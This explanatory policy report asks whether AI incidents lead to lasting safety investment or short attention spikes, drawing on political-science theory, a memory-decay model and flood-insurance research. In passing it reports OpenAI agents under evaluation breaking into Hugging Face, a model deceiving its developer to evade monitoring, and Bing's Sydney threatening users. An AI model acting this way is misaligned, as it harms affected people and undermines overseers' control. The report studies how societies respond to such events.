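# Do AI incidents produce lasting safety investment or short attention spikes?

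## What would count as a lasting response

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Examples include a fatal crash involving a self-driving car and the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under evaluation. A prominent incident tends to bring a burst of news coverage, during which lawmakers announce bills and companies announce safeguards. How much of that response remains a year or five years later is an important question for anyone who expects societies to learn to manage AI by reacting to its early failures.

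Whether a response lasts is hard to judge because outsiders see its beginning far better than the rest. Companies and legislators publicise their announcements, but seldom what they go on to spend, how many people they employ on the work, or how often anyone enforces a new rule. Anthropic, one of the frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models), acknowledged in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside such companies. It estimated that safety work took about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). For staffing, Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) gives only a rough estimate that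 the people working to make AI safe could perhaps share one transatlantic flight. Judging whether a response lasted requires at least three comparable figures, from before the incident, at the height of the response and long afterwards, and Anthropic's one-week estimate provides only one.

### Incidents, spikes and investment

Official definitions differ on whether an event that causes no harm counts as an incident. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the definitions of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. It defines an AI incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm is an "AI hazard". Hazards include near misses,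 which are events that could have caused harm but did not.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with others now in use. The AI Incident Database, a public collection that depends on news reports, includes near misses. The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, mostly does the same, except that it also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The paper lists the border between incident and near miss among the field's unsolved problems.

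The broad sense of "incident", which includes near misses, is more useful for studying responses because lawmakers and companies can be alarmed by an event that hurt nobody. But it introduces a bias. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points out that international aviation rules require no-blame investigations of near misses, and that banking rules treat near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. Outsiders therefore know mostly about the AI near misses that a company chose to disclose or a reporter uncovered, and these probably drew more attention than the ones that stayed hidden.

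An attention spike is a sharp rise in news coverage, searches or political talk that returns to its earlier level within weeks or months. The definition includes the return because attention does not always fall back. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took a growing share of the coverage, some came and went, and some declined. Interest in a theme such as child safety could grow for years even if the press dropped each case within days.

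Safety investment means money, computing power, staff, binding rules or working practices that serve to prevent harm. This definition is hard to apply where safety work meets ordinary product development. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes that computing power is fairly easy to detect and count, but that safety research is harder to tell apart from capabilities research, and that legitimate safety research can itself make models more capable. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a workable dividing line and concluded that a perfect one is not feasible. They also wanted a definition that would hold up if companies reframed their activities to suit it. Similarly, if a company reports more safety work after an incident, part of the increase may be old work under a new label.

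### Five things that can rise

Five kinds of response can follow an incident: attention, promises, resources, binding rules and changes in working practice. They fade at different speeds, and a claim that "the response" lasted or collapsed usually concerns only one of them.

Attention usually fades first. The OECD's news monitor gathers articles on an event for only four days. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* justifies this window as the peak of media coverage.

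A written promise can stay in place while the effort behind it shrinks, so it is weak evidence of a lasting response. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to the problem of controlling AI far more capable than people. Because that amount was fixed, its share of the total would fall as the company acquired more computing power. If a company's computing power quadruples, 20% of the old stock is 5% of the new one, so the company could fully keep such a promise while devoting a shrinking share of its effort to safety.

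Spending on salaries and computing has to be renewed every year, and managers can trim it without telling anyone. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI put the additional computing power for its new safety monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI needs that extra computing power for as long as the monitoring runs, so the temptation to cut it recurs.

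Binding rules tend to last because they stay in force until someone acts to remove them. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets reporting deadlines that don't need to be renewed. A company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report other serious incidents. But a rule can remain in force while companies file few reports and regulators follow up on even fewer.

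Working practice is the hardest of the five to observe from outside. It includes who has to sign off before a model is released, and whether an engineer who notices something odd reports it. These habits can survive a budget cut, but they can also disappear when the people who remember the incident leave, even if every written procedure stays in place.

### The retained share

To compare cases, it helps to have a number for what is left. The retained share is the part of the post-incident rise above the baseline trend that is still there at a later date. The baseline trend is the path that safety investment would have followed without the incident. As a formula:

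retained share = (later level − baseline trend at the later date) ÷ (peak level − baseline trend at the peak)

A hypothetical company has 100 safety staff and quickly raises the number to 140 after an incident. Two years later it has 130. Compared with the original 100, 30 of the 40 added posts remain, a retained share of 75%. But if the company was growing and would have had 120 safety staff by then without the incident, only 10 posts are above the trend, compared with 40 at the peak, and the retained share is 25%.

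The answer depends heavily on the growth assumed to have happened without the incident, which nobody can observe. The table varies only that assumption and keeps the invented company's staff figures fixed.

| Assumed yearly growth without the incident | Safety staff expected after two years | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75% |
| 5% | 110 | 50% |
| About 9.5% | 120 | 25% |
| 14% | 130 | 0% |

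Two analysts can therefore agree on every recorded figure, yet one can conclude that half the response lasted and the other that none of it did, because their estimates of the company's likely growth differ by nine percentage points a year. If growth is above 14%, the share that lasted is negative, meaning the company ends up with fewer safety staff than it would have had without the incident.

The measure is also unstable when the original rise was small. If there were only four extra posts at the peak, a single resignation changes the result by 25 percentage points. Another weakness is that it describes only one date and ignores the time between the peak and that date. If the invented company's surplus over the trend shrank steadily from 40 posts to 10 across the two years, the incident still led to about 50 person-years of additional work. Some of that work, such as a test suite, may remain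 useful after the people who built it have moved to other teams.

### Fast growth and overlapping incidents

An analyst might assume a flat baseline in a mature industry and not be far wrong, but frontier AI companies are growing too fast for that. Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing fourfold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A company that grew at that rate and always gave safety the same fraction of its computing power would quadruple its safety computing every year, even without an incident. If it only tripled its safety computing in the year after an incident, it could truthfully announce a large increase but would still have fallen below its trend.

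Safety teams can also grow for reasons unrelated to incidents. Axios' *Help wanted* (July 2026) described labs strengthening their safety teams because their models were becoming more powerful. OpenAI, for example, was advertising for a researcher on biological and chemical risks at a base salary of $295,000 to $445,000. Such hiring is part of the baseline, even when it happens to follow an incident.

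Measuring safety as a share of the whole company corrects for overall growth, but that share also depends on how fast other parts of the company grow. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related roles had grown within a year from 17% to 31% of open positions at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. All research roles made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. A safety team at such a company could double in size and still become a smaller share of it. Anthropic itself has cautioned that safety's share of computing power does not show the total safety effort, because safety research usually needs far less computing than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Counts and shares are both useful, because a count better reflects how much protection a company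 is paying for, while a share better reflects how it ranks safety against its other aims.

Another way to estimate the baseline is to look at a similar company that had no incident, but this works poorly for AI. There are few frontier labs, they watch one another closely, and an alarming failure at one may well lead the others to add safeguards too. The comparison company would then be responding to the same incident, which would make the estimate of its effect too low.

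A two-year follow-up period is rarely free of other incidents. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) counted 279 additions to the AI Incident Database between the start of 2025 and that autumn. Most would not change a budget, but one large incident is enough to distort the measurement. Suppose the invented company had a second incident after 18 months and added 15 safety staff because of it, bringing its total to 130 at the two-year mark. Without them it would have had 115, five below the trend of 120. The first incident's retained share would be −12.5%, but an observer who knew only the total would report 25%.

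Analysts can treat a run of incidents as one long shock, and sometimes they have no choice. Sidhu and colleagues point out that there is no agreed rule for when one incident ends or whether repeats of the same failure count once or many times. Combining incidents may also better reflect how policy changes. The privacy specialist Simon MacDougall said at a panel in Dublin that the biggest event does not always produce the new regulation, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all play a part (Bracy, 2026, *AI risks are here*). The drawback is that analysts can no longer tell which incident produced which change.

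### When fading is no loss

A low retained share is not always bad, because people react to a shock before they understand it, and their first reaction can be excessive or address the wrong problem. Hoffmann, who sorted cases from the AI Incident Database by how the harm came about, gives reason to expect the second mistake. Security measures can reduce misuse of AI systems and attacks on them, but they do nothing about what Hoffmann calls integration harm, the unintended harmful effects of deploying a system in a particular setting. The database also over-represents attention-grabbing cases because it relies on journalism. A company that tightened security after an integration harm and relaxed it a year later would have a retained share close to zero, but might have lost very little protection against that harm.

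The resources used for a response can also fall for good reasons. If engineers find a way to do the same monitoring with half the computing power, the resource figure drops even though the protection is unchanged. Some responses last when they should have ended, such as filling in a reporting form that no one reads. The retained share measures only persistence, so judging whether a response was worth keeping requires separate evidence about the harm it prevents.

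### What the different kinds of evidence can contribute

No single body of evidence covers attention, promises, resources, rules and practice together. Theories of public attention suggest why concern fades and which responses should outlast it. Floods and earthquakes have clear dates and records of behaviour before and after, so researchers can estimate a baseline trend with some confidence. The analogy to AI is doubtful, however, because natural disasters have no developer who could have made different design choices. Accidents and data breaches are closer to AI incidents because they involve organisations that failed and then had to decide how much to change. AI incident databases are most useful for studying attention. Older AI failures allow years of follow-up, but there are few of them and they come from a time when the industry was smaller.

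Company records are the most direct evidence of resources, but outsiders see only parts of them. Epoch AI keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, which could show whether advertisements for safety roles jump after an incident and then subside. However, Denain and Hutcheson warn that a posting shows a job a company wants to fill and does not reliably show its current staffing. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* counts publications instead, though its author doubts that the count tracks real effort. Better data may become available. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) recommends that companies track researcher headcount and how computing power is distributed. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes regular, externally audited reports on how computing power is used. Several years of such reports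 would let an analyst estimate the baseline trend from data. Legislative timelines already offer nearly this kind of record because bills leave dated public records, but an enactment date does not show whether the law was enforced.

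## Theories of why attention fades and why some responses outlast it

Political scientists were studying how public problems gain and lose attention long before AI became one. They broadly agree that attention spikes end, but differ on how much policy outlasts them.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that Americans rarely keep their attention on one domestic problem for long, even if it is important and remains unsolved. He divided this "issue-attention cycle" into five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a harmful condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but most people have not noticed it. In the second, a dramatic series of events, such as the American urban riots of 1965 to 1967, brings on what Downs called "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". People are suddenly worried about the problem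 but confident that society can solve it quickly.

In the third stage they realise that a solution would take both money and sacrifice, because many problems come from arrangements that benefit somebody. Driving, for example, causes congestion and smog but also gives millions of people a mobility they want to keep. Interest declines in the fourth stage as some people become discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid thinking about it, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached the stage of alarmed discovery and has the advantage of being new. The old issue ends up in a post-problem stage of low attention with occasional revivals.

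Downs wrote that the institutions and programmes governments set up during the period of enthusiasm "almost always persist", and that a problem that has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government founded for its War on Poverty. It still existed in 1972 and many of its programmes had done well, but it had far less funding than a decisive reduction in poverty would have required. Congress replaced the office with another agency within three years, but Head Start, a preschool programme the office had launched, outlived it by decades. Downs's theory therefore predicts that the retained share will be low for attention, high for the existence of institutions, and somewhere in between for their budgets.

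Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, pointed out that Downs did not make clear whether the public realises the cost before or after the government acts. If people balk at the cost before a law passes, their enthusiasm may have no lasting effect. If they balk afterwards, agencies and programmes already exist, and these do not disappear on their own when interest drops. How quickly the legislature acts could therefore matter as much as how alarmed the public is.

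Peters and Hogwood also tested the theory, using 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade for such activity. In areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, activity averaged 66% more after the peak decade than before it, which supports Downs's claim that the cycle is lopsided.

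The 66% figure probably overstates how much activity remains after a peak. The first "decade" in the data covers less than seven years and the last more than twelve, which makes later activity look larger. Using each area's share of all federal reorganisation avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Welfare's share was 2–3% before its peak of 10% in the 1960s and 5% afterwards. Transportation's share fell from 11% to 4%, no higher than its average over the three earlier decades. The measure also counts abolishing an agency as activity, so it is a more reliable indicator of continuing political attention than of continuing protection.

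A replacement often survives instead of the original response. In commerce policy, 76% of the organisational changes of the 1940s replaced an existing body with a new one, up from 38% in the 1930s. Checking only whether the original agency still existed would miss this continuity.

Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle, usually those with three features: only a minority suffers from the problem, the arrangements that cause it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting in itself. Most AI incidents so far fit the first two, since they directly hurt few people and involve products that many people use. The third is doubtful because AI stays in the news for its scientific results, its effect on jobs and the money it attracts. Concern about its safety could therefore revive without a new incident.

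### Policy windows and focusing events

Downs concentrated on the public, while the political scientist John Kingdon, in a theory first published in 1984, asked how a problem that people notice turns into a policy. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* outlines his theory, which describes three largely separate "streams": a problem stream of conditions that policymakers think need action, a policy stream of proposals, and a political stream that includes the public mood and who holds office. When all three come together, a "policy window" opens for a short time and a proposal has a much better chance of becoming law. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs spend time and money trying to join the streams. Hudson, in *Policy Windows*, repeats Kingdon's comparison to a launch window in space flight, where a mission that misses the window has to wait until conditions are right again.

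On this view, the size of a spike is a poor guide to what will remain. Two incidents could cause equal alarm but only one lead to a law, because only that one happened when a workable proposal and a willing government were available. The theory explains less about what happens to the law afterwards. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) notes that Kingdon's framework has had trouble explaining why policy so often stays stable for long periods.

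A focusing event, a sudden and visible harm that pushes an issue onto the political agenda, can open a policy window. Thomas Birkland, the political scientist most closely associated with the concept, defined it more strictly. Under his definition, a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Many AI near misses don't meet the last condition, because a company may know about one for weeks before anyone outside does.

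Many disasters do not stay on the national agenda for long. Birkland's explanation centres on mobilisation, in which organised groups use an event to press for changes they already wanted. Where no such group exists, the event may produce sympathy and relief money but little pressure for new policy. His work suggests that the attention that remains after a spike depends heavily on who is organised around the problem, and less on the damage alone.

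### Punctuated equilibrium

In 1993, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones proposed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, in which policy barely changes for years and then shifts abruptly. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (2010), they argue that when an issue emerges, governments often create institutions that last for decades.

The stable periods depend on what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly. A small set of institutions controls decisions in some area, and a widely accepted idea, such as economic growth or national defence, justifies the arrangement. Outsiders have little access and little reason to want it. Their *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* compares the negative feedback that maintains this stability to a thermostat. When pressure pushes policy one way, opponents mobilise and push it back, so most shocks have little effect.

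In positive feedback, a change makes further change more likely. One cause is imitation, as when politicians take up a subject because others have done so. Another is that people can attend to only a few aspects of a complicated question at once, so their behaviour can change abruptly when they notice one they had neglected. Baumgartner and Jones cite the American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars and grew out of new legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied.

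The theory therefore predicts that negative feedback should bring policy back to about where it was after most incidents, but that after a few, policy should reach a new level and stay there for decades. An average would hide this pattern. If four incidents have no lasting effect and a fifth keeps its full effect, the mean retained share is 20%, even though none of the five retained 20%.

Downs and punctuated equilibrium theory both allow institutions to outlive public interest, but they disagree about how well those institutions do afterward. For Downs, an agency that survives the cycle has lost the public pressure that would have won it enough money to solve the problem. For Baumgartner and Jones, public indifference can help an institution, since a policy monopoly works best when outsiders leave it alone. An agency whose budget keeps shrinking while its legal powers stay the same would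 fit Downs better, and one that keeps both its budget and its powers would fit punctuated equilibrium. Kingdon's theory is compatible with either, and Jones and Baumgartner consider it most relevant when new principles are under discussion.

Under punctuated equilibrium theory, even long-lasting responses may not be permanent, because a policy monopoly can last for decades and then collapse quickly once people see the issue differently. A lasting institution also may not be devoted to safety. Jones and Baumgartner describe how officials who accept a favourable view of an industry begin to promote it. A wave of enthusiasm about AI's economic value could create durable bodies whose main purpose is to speed up its adoption.

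### A model of conversation and records

These theories predict the direction of an effect but not its size. A 2019 mathematical model of fading attention by Cristian Candia and colleagues divides collective memory into communicative memory, which depends on people talking about something, and cultural memory, which depends on lasting records such as texts and monuments. *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity in inventors and physicists* (2020) illustrates the difference with the September 11, 2001 attacks, which New Yorkers remembered through both the conversations that followed and physical reminders.

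In the model all attention begins as conversation, with a starting level of N. Conversation dies away at rate p, and it also turns into records at rate r. The records themselves fade at rate q. Conversation after t years is therefore N·e^(−(p+r)t), because it loses attention in both ways at once. Records gain r times the current level of conversation and lose q times their own level. Adding the two gives total attention:

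S(t) = N/(p+r−q) × [(p−q)e^(−(p+r)t) + r e^(−qt)]

The first term in the square brackets shrinks quickly and shapes the early fall. The second shrinks more slowly, at rate q, and forms the long tail. The fraction in front scales the result so that S equals N at the start. The rates describe continuous loss, so a p of 2 per year would, on its own, remove about 86% of attention within a year.

In an invented incident with N = 100, p = 2, r = 0.2 and q = 0.1 per year, total attention after one year is about 19, with 11 from conversation and 8 from records. Records become the larger source after roughly 14 months. After five years the total is about 6, nearly all of it from records. The table changes one value at a time.

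| Case | Start | After 1 year | After 5 years | Share of the start left after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 100 | 19 | 5.8 | 5.8% |
| Spike twice as large (N = 200) | 200 | 37 | 11.6 | 5.8% |
| Records form twice as fast (r = 0.4) | 100 | 23 | 10.5 | 10.5% |
| Records form five times as fast (r = 1) | 100 | 34 | 20.9 | 20.9% |
| Records fade half as fast (q = 0.05) | 100 | 19 | 7.2 | 7.2% |

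Doubling the spike doubles attention at every date but doesn't change the share that lasts. Doubling r leaves the spike unchanged and nearly doubles that share. After five years, attention is similar in the two cases, at 11.6 units with the doubled spike and 10.5 with the doubled r. But the bigger spike adds 100 units at the start to gain about six after five years, while faster record-making gains almost five without any additional alarm. For safety, the equivalent of a record would be a statute, a mandatory test or a permanent post, and r would be the rate at which a worried public and its representatives produce them.

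The equation has good support in its original field. Candia and colleagues fitted it to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million patents, and to online interest in songs, films and athletes. It described the decline in attention better than two earlier formulas that had no separate stage for records. But these declines were slow, with songs staying in communicative memory for about 5.6 years and athletes for 20 to 30. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) argues that a model on a yearly scale does not suit day-to-day changes, which include those in the first weeks after an incident. The equation also describes attention, not spending or law, so applying it to safety investment is only an analogy. It cannot represent a statute creating an agency that then campaigns for its own budget, which is the kind of self-support that punctuated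 equilibrium emphasises.

### Forgetting and updating

A decline in attention does not prove that people have forgotten. Someone who buys a smoke alarm after a neighbour's fire may never think about fires again and still be safer for years. A person who remembers the lesson of an event has no reason to return to their old behaviour just because time has passed. So if people let their flood insurance lapse a few years after a flood, although the river is as dangerous as before, forgetting is a more likely explanation than learning.

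Some decline is rational, however, because years without incidents are also evidence about the risk. Suppose a safety manager starts with a belief equivalent to having seen one serious incident in ten years. After a year with another incident, the manager's estimate is two in eleven, or about 18% a year. After five more years without one, the estimate is two in sixteen, or 12.5%, which is almost a third lower even though the manager has forgotten nothing.

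But the baseline also falls. Without the incident, the manager's estimate would have been 9.1% after the first year and 6.3% five years later. The incident added 9.1 percentage points at first and still adds about 6.3, or 69% of its original effect. A manager who started with more evidence would have reacted less, but more of that reaction would have lasted. In the decay example, less than 6% of the starting attention was left after five years. If a company's safety effort fell that quickly when its systems had become no safer, years without an incident would, on their own, be a weak justification for the drop.

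The calculation assumes that the risk stays constant, which is doubtful for AI. If models become more capable each year, a quiet period with older models is weaker evidence about the danger of new ones. Better safeguards, however, could justify a faster decline in concern. In both cases, a company should change course because of information about the systems, and should be able to state that information.

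### The dispute over warning shots

A warning shot is an AI incident that people take as evidence of a larger danger to come. Some advocates of AI safety hope that one will prompt governments to act before a catastrophe. They reason that most people find severe AI risks speculative, that a limited disaster would make those risks concrete, and that politicians would then support measures they now reject.

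Gwern argues in *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?* that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The essay starts with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023. Some observers saw an early sign of dangerous behaviour, but others saw a funny, easily fixed bug, and Sydney became a joke and then a familiar part of the internet. Gwern argues that most warning shots will probably be received this way, because by definition they do little harm and a weak system's early attempt at deception will look clumsy. On this account, people who say they will worry once they see a warning shot are only promising to worry once something convinces them.

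In Gwern's account, people may remember a near miss well and still take it as reassurance, because nothing terrible happened. Engineers call this pattern normalisation of deviance, in which staff come to treat a fault as normal after it occurs repeatedly without disaster. Better records would not necessarily help, because people can take a long list of harmless failures as evidence that failures are harmless. This objection is weaker for incidents that injure people, where the harm is not in dispute, although its cause may be. After the Hugging Face incident, one advocate argued that the reaction would have been much stronger if the victim had been a hospital, an airport or a service that ordinary people rely on.

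Leicht, in *Against Wake-Up Calls*, accepts that a shock may change policy but doubts that the change will be in the right direction. Leicht's main example is the Maginot Line. France stepped up work on these fortifications along its border with Germany in the 1930s, as the German threat grew. The alarm was justified and the response lasted, but the line was a defence against the previous war, and in 1940 German motorised forces went around it through the Ardennes.

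Leicht gives several reasons to expect similar mistakes with AI. An AI-assisted cyberattack may look like any other cyberattack until long after politicians have responded, so they may tighten network security and leave AI models alone. The origin of an engineered pandemic could take years to establish. Because AI developers have strong incentives to prevent the largest harms, the first shock to reach the public could well be something more ordinary, such as a damaging deepfake. Laws and political positions would then form around that problem. Leicht suspects that the first shock matters most, because politicians will already have taken sides when later ones occur.

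The history Peters and Hogwood collected only partly supports the last claim. Governments frequently rebuilt their first response, so an early mistake need not be permanent. But Peters and Hogwood point out that the second round is different, because by then there is an agency with staff to protect and there are beneficiaries to consult. Correcting a misdirected AI law would probably be possible, but harder than writing a good one at the start.

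The usual reply to both objections is that the outcome depends on preparation. People are less likely to laugh off a failure if they already understand why it would be alarming, and politicians are less likely to reach for an outdated bill if a suitable one already exists. Leicht ends up close to this position, calling for better ways to trace harms to AI and for broader coalitions formed in advance. Some advocates go further and want plans for the first 72 hours of a crisis, because they think the earliest plausible explanation tends to stick.

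Kingdon's theory supports this reply, and the decay model shows why time is short. With the values used above, 58% of the original conversation remains after three months but only 4% after eighteen. A proposal that is ready when the incident happens can use attention that will have faded by the time a committee drafts a new one.

Preparation alone is not enough. A US bill to require screening of synthetic DNA orders had support from industry and biosecurity advocates but no recent attack to make it urgent, and it sat in a congressional committee for more than seven months without progress. The case for preparation is also easy to confirm in hindsight, because almost any law that follows a disaster resembles an earlier proposal. A fair test would compare similar incidents with and without a developed proposal at hand, and check years later whether the prepared responses had lasted longer and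 addressed the right danger.

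## What people and governments do after natural disasters

Natural disasters are the best-documented case of sudden harm followed by a burst of protective effort. Because they strike different places in different years, researchers can use unaffected places to estimate how affected places would have changed without the disaster.

### Flood insurance after a flood

*Learning about an Infrequent Event* (Gallagher 2013) measured how long floods affect the demand for flood insurance in the United States. Ordinary American home insurance excludes flood damage, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through the federal government's National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP). In the years Gallagher studied, the government set prices by flood zone and did not raise them for homes that had flooded. A rise in purchases after a flood therefore most likely meant that people had become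 more worried about the next one.

Gallagher combined counts of all federal flood insurance policies with records of 643 large floods between 1990 and 2007 for which the president declared a disaster. A declaration covers whole counties, but often only some of their communities flood. Gallagher therefore used records of more than 800,000 federal payments for damage to public property, and treated a community as flooded if at least one payment was for damage there. About a third of the communities in declared counties counted as flooded.

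The analysis compares insurance policies per person in each year before and after a flood with the year just before it. It adjusts for each community's usual level of insurance and for statewide changes in each year. The method assumes that the exact year of a flood is random. The data fit this assumption, since insurance was not trending upward before the floods.

Flood insurance policies per person were 8% higher in the year of a flood and 9% higher a year later, then declined steadily. After nine years they were no longer statistically distinguishable from the pre-flood level. A second flood in the same community produced the same spike and decline, and costlier floods did not raise purchases more than less costly ones.

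People who had only seen a flood on the news also bought more flood insurance. In unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, purchases rose by about a third as much as in the flooded community and stayed higher for six years. Local stations in markets with a declared flood carried more than three times as many flood stories as stations elsewhere. The response was no stronger when the flooded place had a flood history similar to the viewers' own, although a flood there should have been better evidence of their own risk.

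Kousky (2017), in *Disasters as Learning Experiences or Disasters as Policy Opportunities?*, points out that some of the rise in flooded places may reflect compliance rather than worry, because people who receive federal disaster aid have to maintain flood insurance. This requirement can't easily explain the increase in unflooded communities, where few people would have received aid.

### Learning with forgetting

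A rise after a flood is not necessarily an overreaction, since a flood is evidence about risk. Gallagher therefore tested whether the pattern fits people who learn from the whole historical record. In the standard model, a homeowner who has observed S floods in t years estimates the yearly chance of a flood as:

(S + α) ÷ (t + α + β)

Here α and β describe what the homeowner believed before seeing any evidence. The alternative model has the same form but multiplies each year's evidence by a factor δ for every year that has passed since, so if δ is below 1, an old flood counts for less than a recent one.

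The two models predict very different responses. Suppose, ignoring prior beliefs, that a town has 50 years of records and then floods. For someone who weighs all years equally, the flood adds 1/51, or about 2 percentage points, to the estimated yearly risk. After nine dry years, it still adds 1/60, or 1.7 points, 85% of the original effect. Someone with a δ of 0.8 (an invented value) relies on the equivalent of only five years of evidence, so the flood adds 20 points at first but only 2.7 points, or 13% as much, nine years later.

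Gallagher observed a large jump followed by a fast decline. In simulations of both models using county flood histories since 1958, the full-memory model could not match both the size of the jump and the speed of the decline. The best fit always had a δ below 1.

The decline in insurance may be due to people moving rather than forgetting, since newcomers may know nothing of floods that happened before they arrived. Gallagher found that a model in which residents remember everything since their arrival, but nothing earlier, could also produce the spike and decline. Insurance fell back quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed close to its higher level in shrinking ones, which supports this explanation, but counties with many new arrivals did not differ significantly from those with few. The cause matters because a reminder may be enough for people who have forgotten, whereas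 newcomers need to learn about the danger for the first time.

### How long households keep a policy

Gallagher's data are community totals, so they don't show who dropped out. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) tracked individual policies across the whole programme from 2001 to 2009. Half of new policies lapsed within two to four years. Of the 841,000 that began in 2001, 73% were still in force after one year, 49% after two and 20% after eight.

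In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans, the number of policies in force grew by 14.3%, three to four times as fast as in earlier years. The table compares 2006 buyers with buyers from the years before and after.

| Year of purchase | New policies | Still in force after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 986,000 | 78% | 65% | 55% |
| 2005 | 849,000 | 76% | 63% | 53% |
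| 2006 | 1,299,000 | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| 2007 | 974,000 | 74% | 58% | Not available |

People who bought policies in 2006 kept them for slightly less time than buyers from the two previous years, but about as long as buyers from 2007. Katrina brought in many more customers, and they were not unusually quick to leave. The national total did not fall back in the next three years, because new buyers replaced those who left. Overall protection can stay stable even when many individuals drop their policies.

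A flood insurance policy also ends when its owner moves, even if the next owner buys another. Moving cannot account for all the lapses, since Americans typically stayed in one home for five to six years. Following only new buyers also understates how long policyholders overall keep their insurance. *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance*, published in Resources, reports that close to 30% of single-family policies in 2012 were more than six years old.

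Homeowners with a federally backed mortgage in a high-risk flood zone must have flood insurance, yet people in those zones kept their policies no longer than people elsewhere. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues suggest that banks ask for proof of insurance when they issue a mortgage but may not check whether the owner renews. After a 1998 flood in Vermont, federal officials found that 84% of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no flood insurance, and that the law required 45% of those uninsured owners to have it.

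Insurance coverage can fall for reasons other than people forgetting past disasters. A recent reform brought federal premiums closer to each home's actual risk, and Econofact reports that it raised the number of households not renewing their policies each year from 31,000 to 84,000. Gallagher's study avoids this problem because prices barely changed in real terms during the period it covers.

### What voters reward

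Governments can keep up protection that individuals would let lapse, but only if politicians have a reason to pay for it. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in American counties with results from the five presidential elections between 1988 and 2004. It separated relief, which pays for damage after a disaster, from preparedness, which includes flood control and emergency planning. It then used changes within each county, adjusted for national swings, to estimate how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party.

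Increasing disaster relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.8 percentage points, or roughly one additional vote per $27,000. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect, not spending on shared benefits such as clearing debris. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness spending appeared to save far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two presidential terms reduced disaster damage in the next term by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion per term, so an extra $6.7 million of spending saved $49.4 million, or about $7.37 per dollar, within one term. Including later terms, and allowing for interest and wear on the projects, each dollar saved about $15.

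The $15 figure is uncertain. Given the margin of error in the underlying estimate, the saving within one term could plausibly be anywhere from under $2 to about $13. The $15 figure is also an average over projects that the government chose to fund, so the next dollar would save less if officials fund the most urgent projects first. Even so, preparedness probably deserved more money than it received, since the federal government spent an average of $195 million a year on it between 1985 and 2004, compared with $3.05 billion on relief.

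These results imply that politicians have little electoral incentive to spend on prevention. A president who funds a flood barrier spends the money immediately and may have left office before the next flood. If the barrier works, voters cannot see the damage it prevented, whereas a family that receives a relief payment knows what it gained. Projects that began and ended within a single presidential term earned no votes either, so delay is not the whole explanation.

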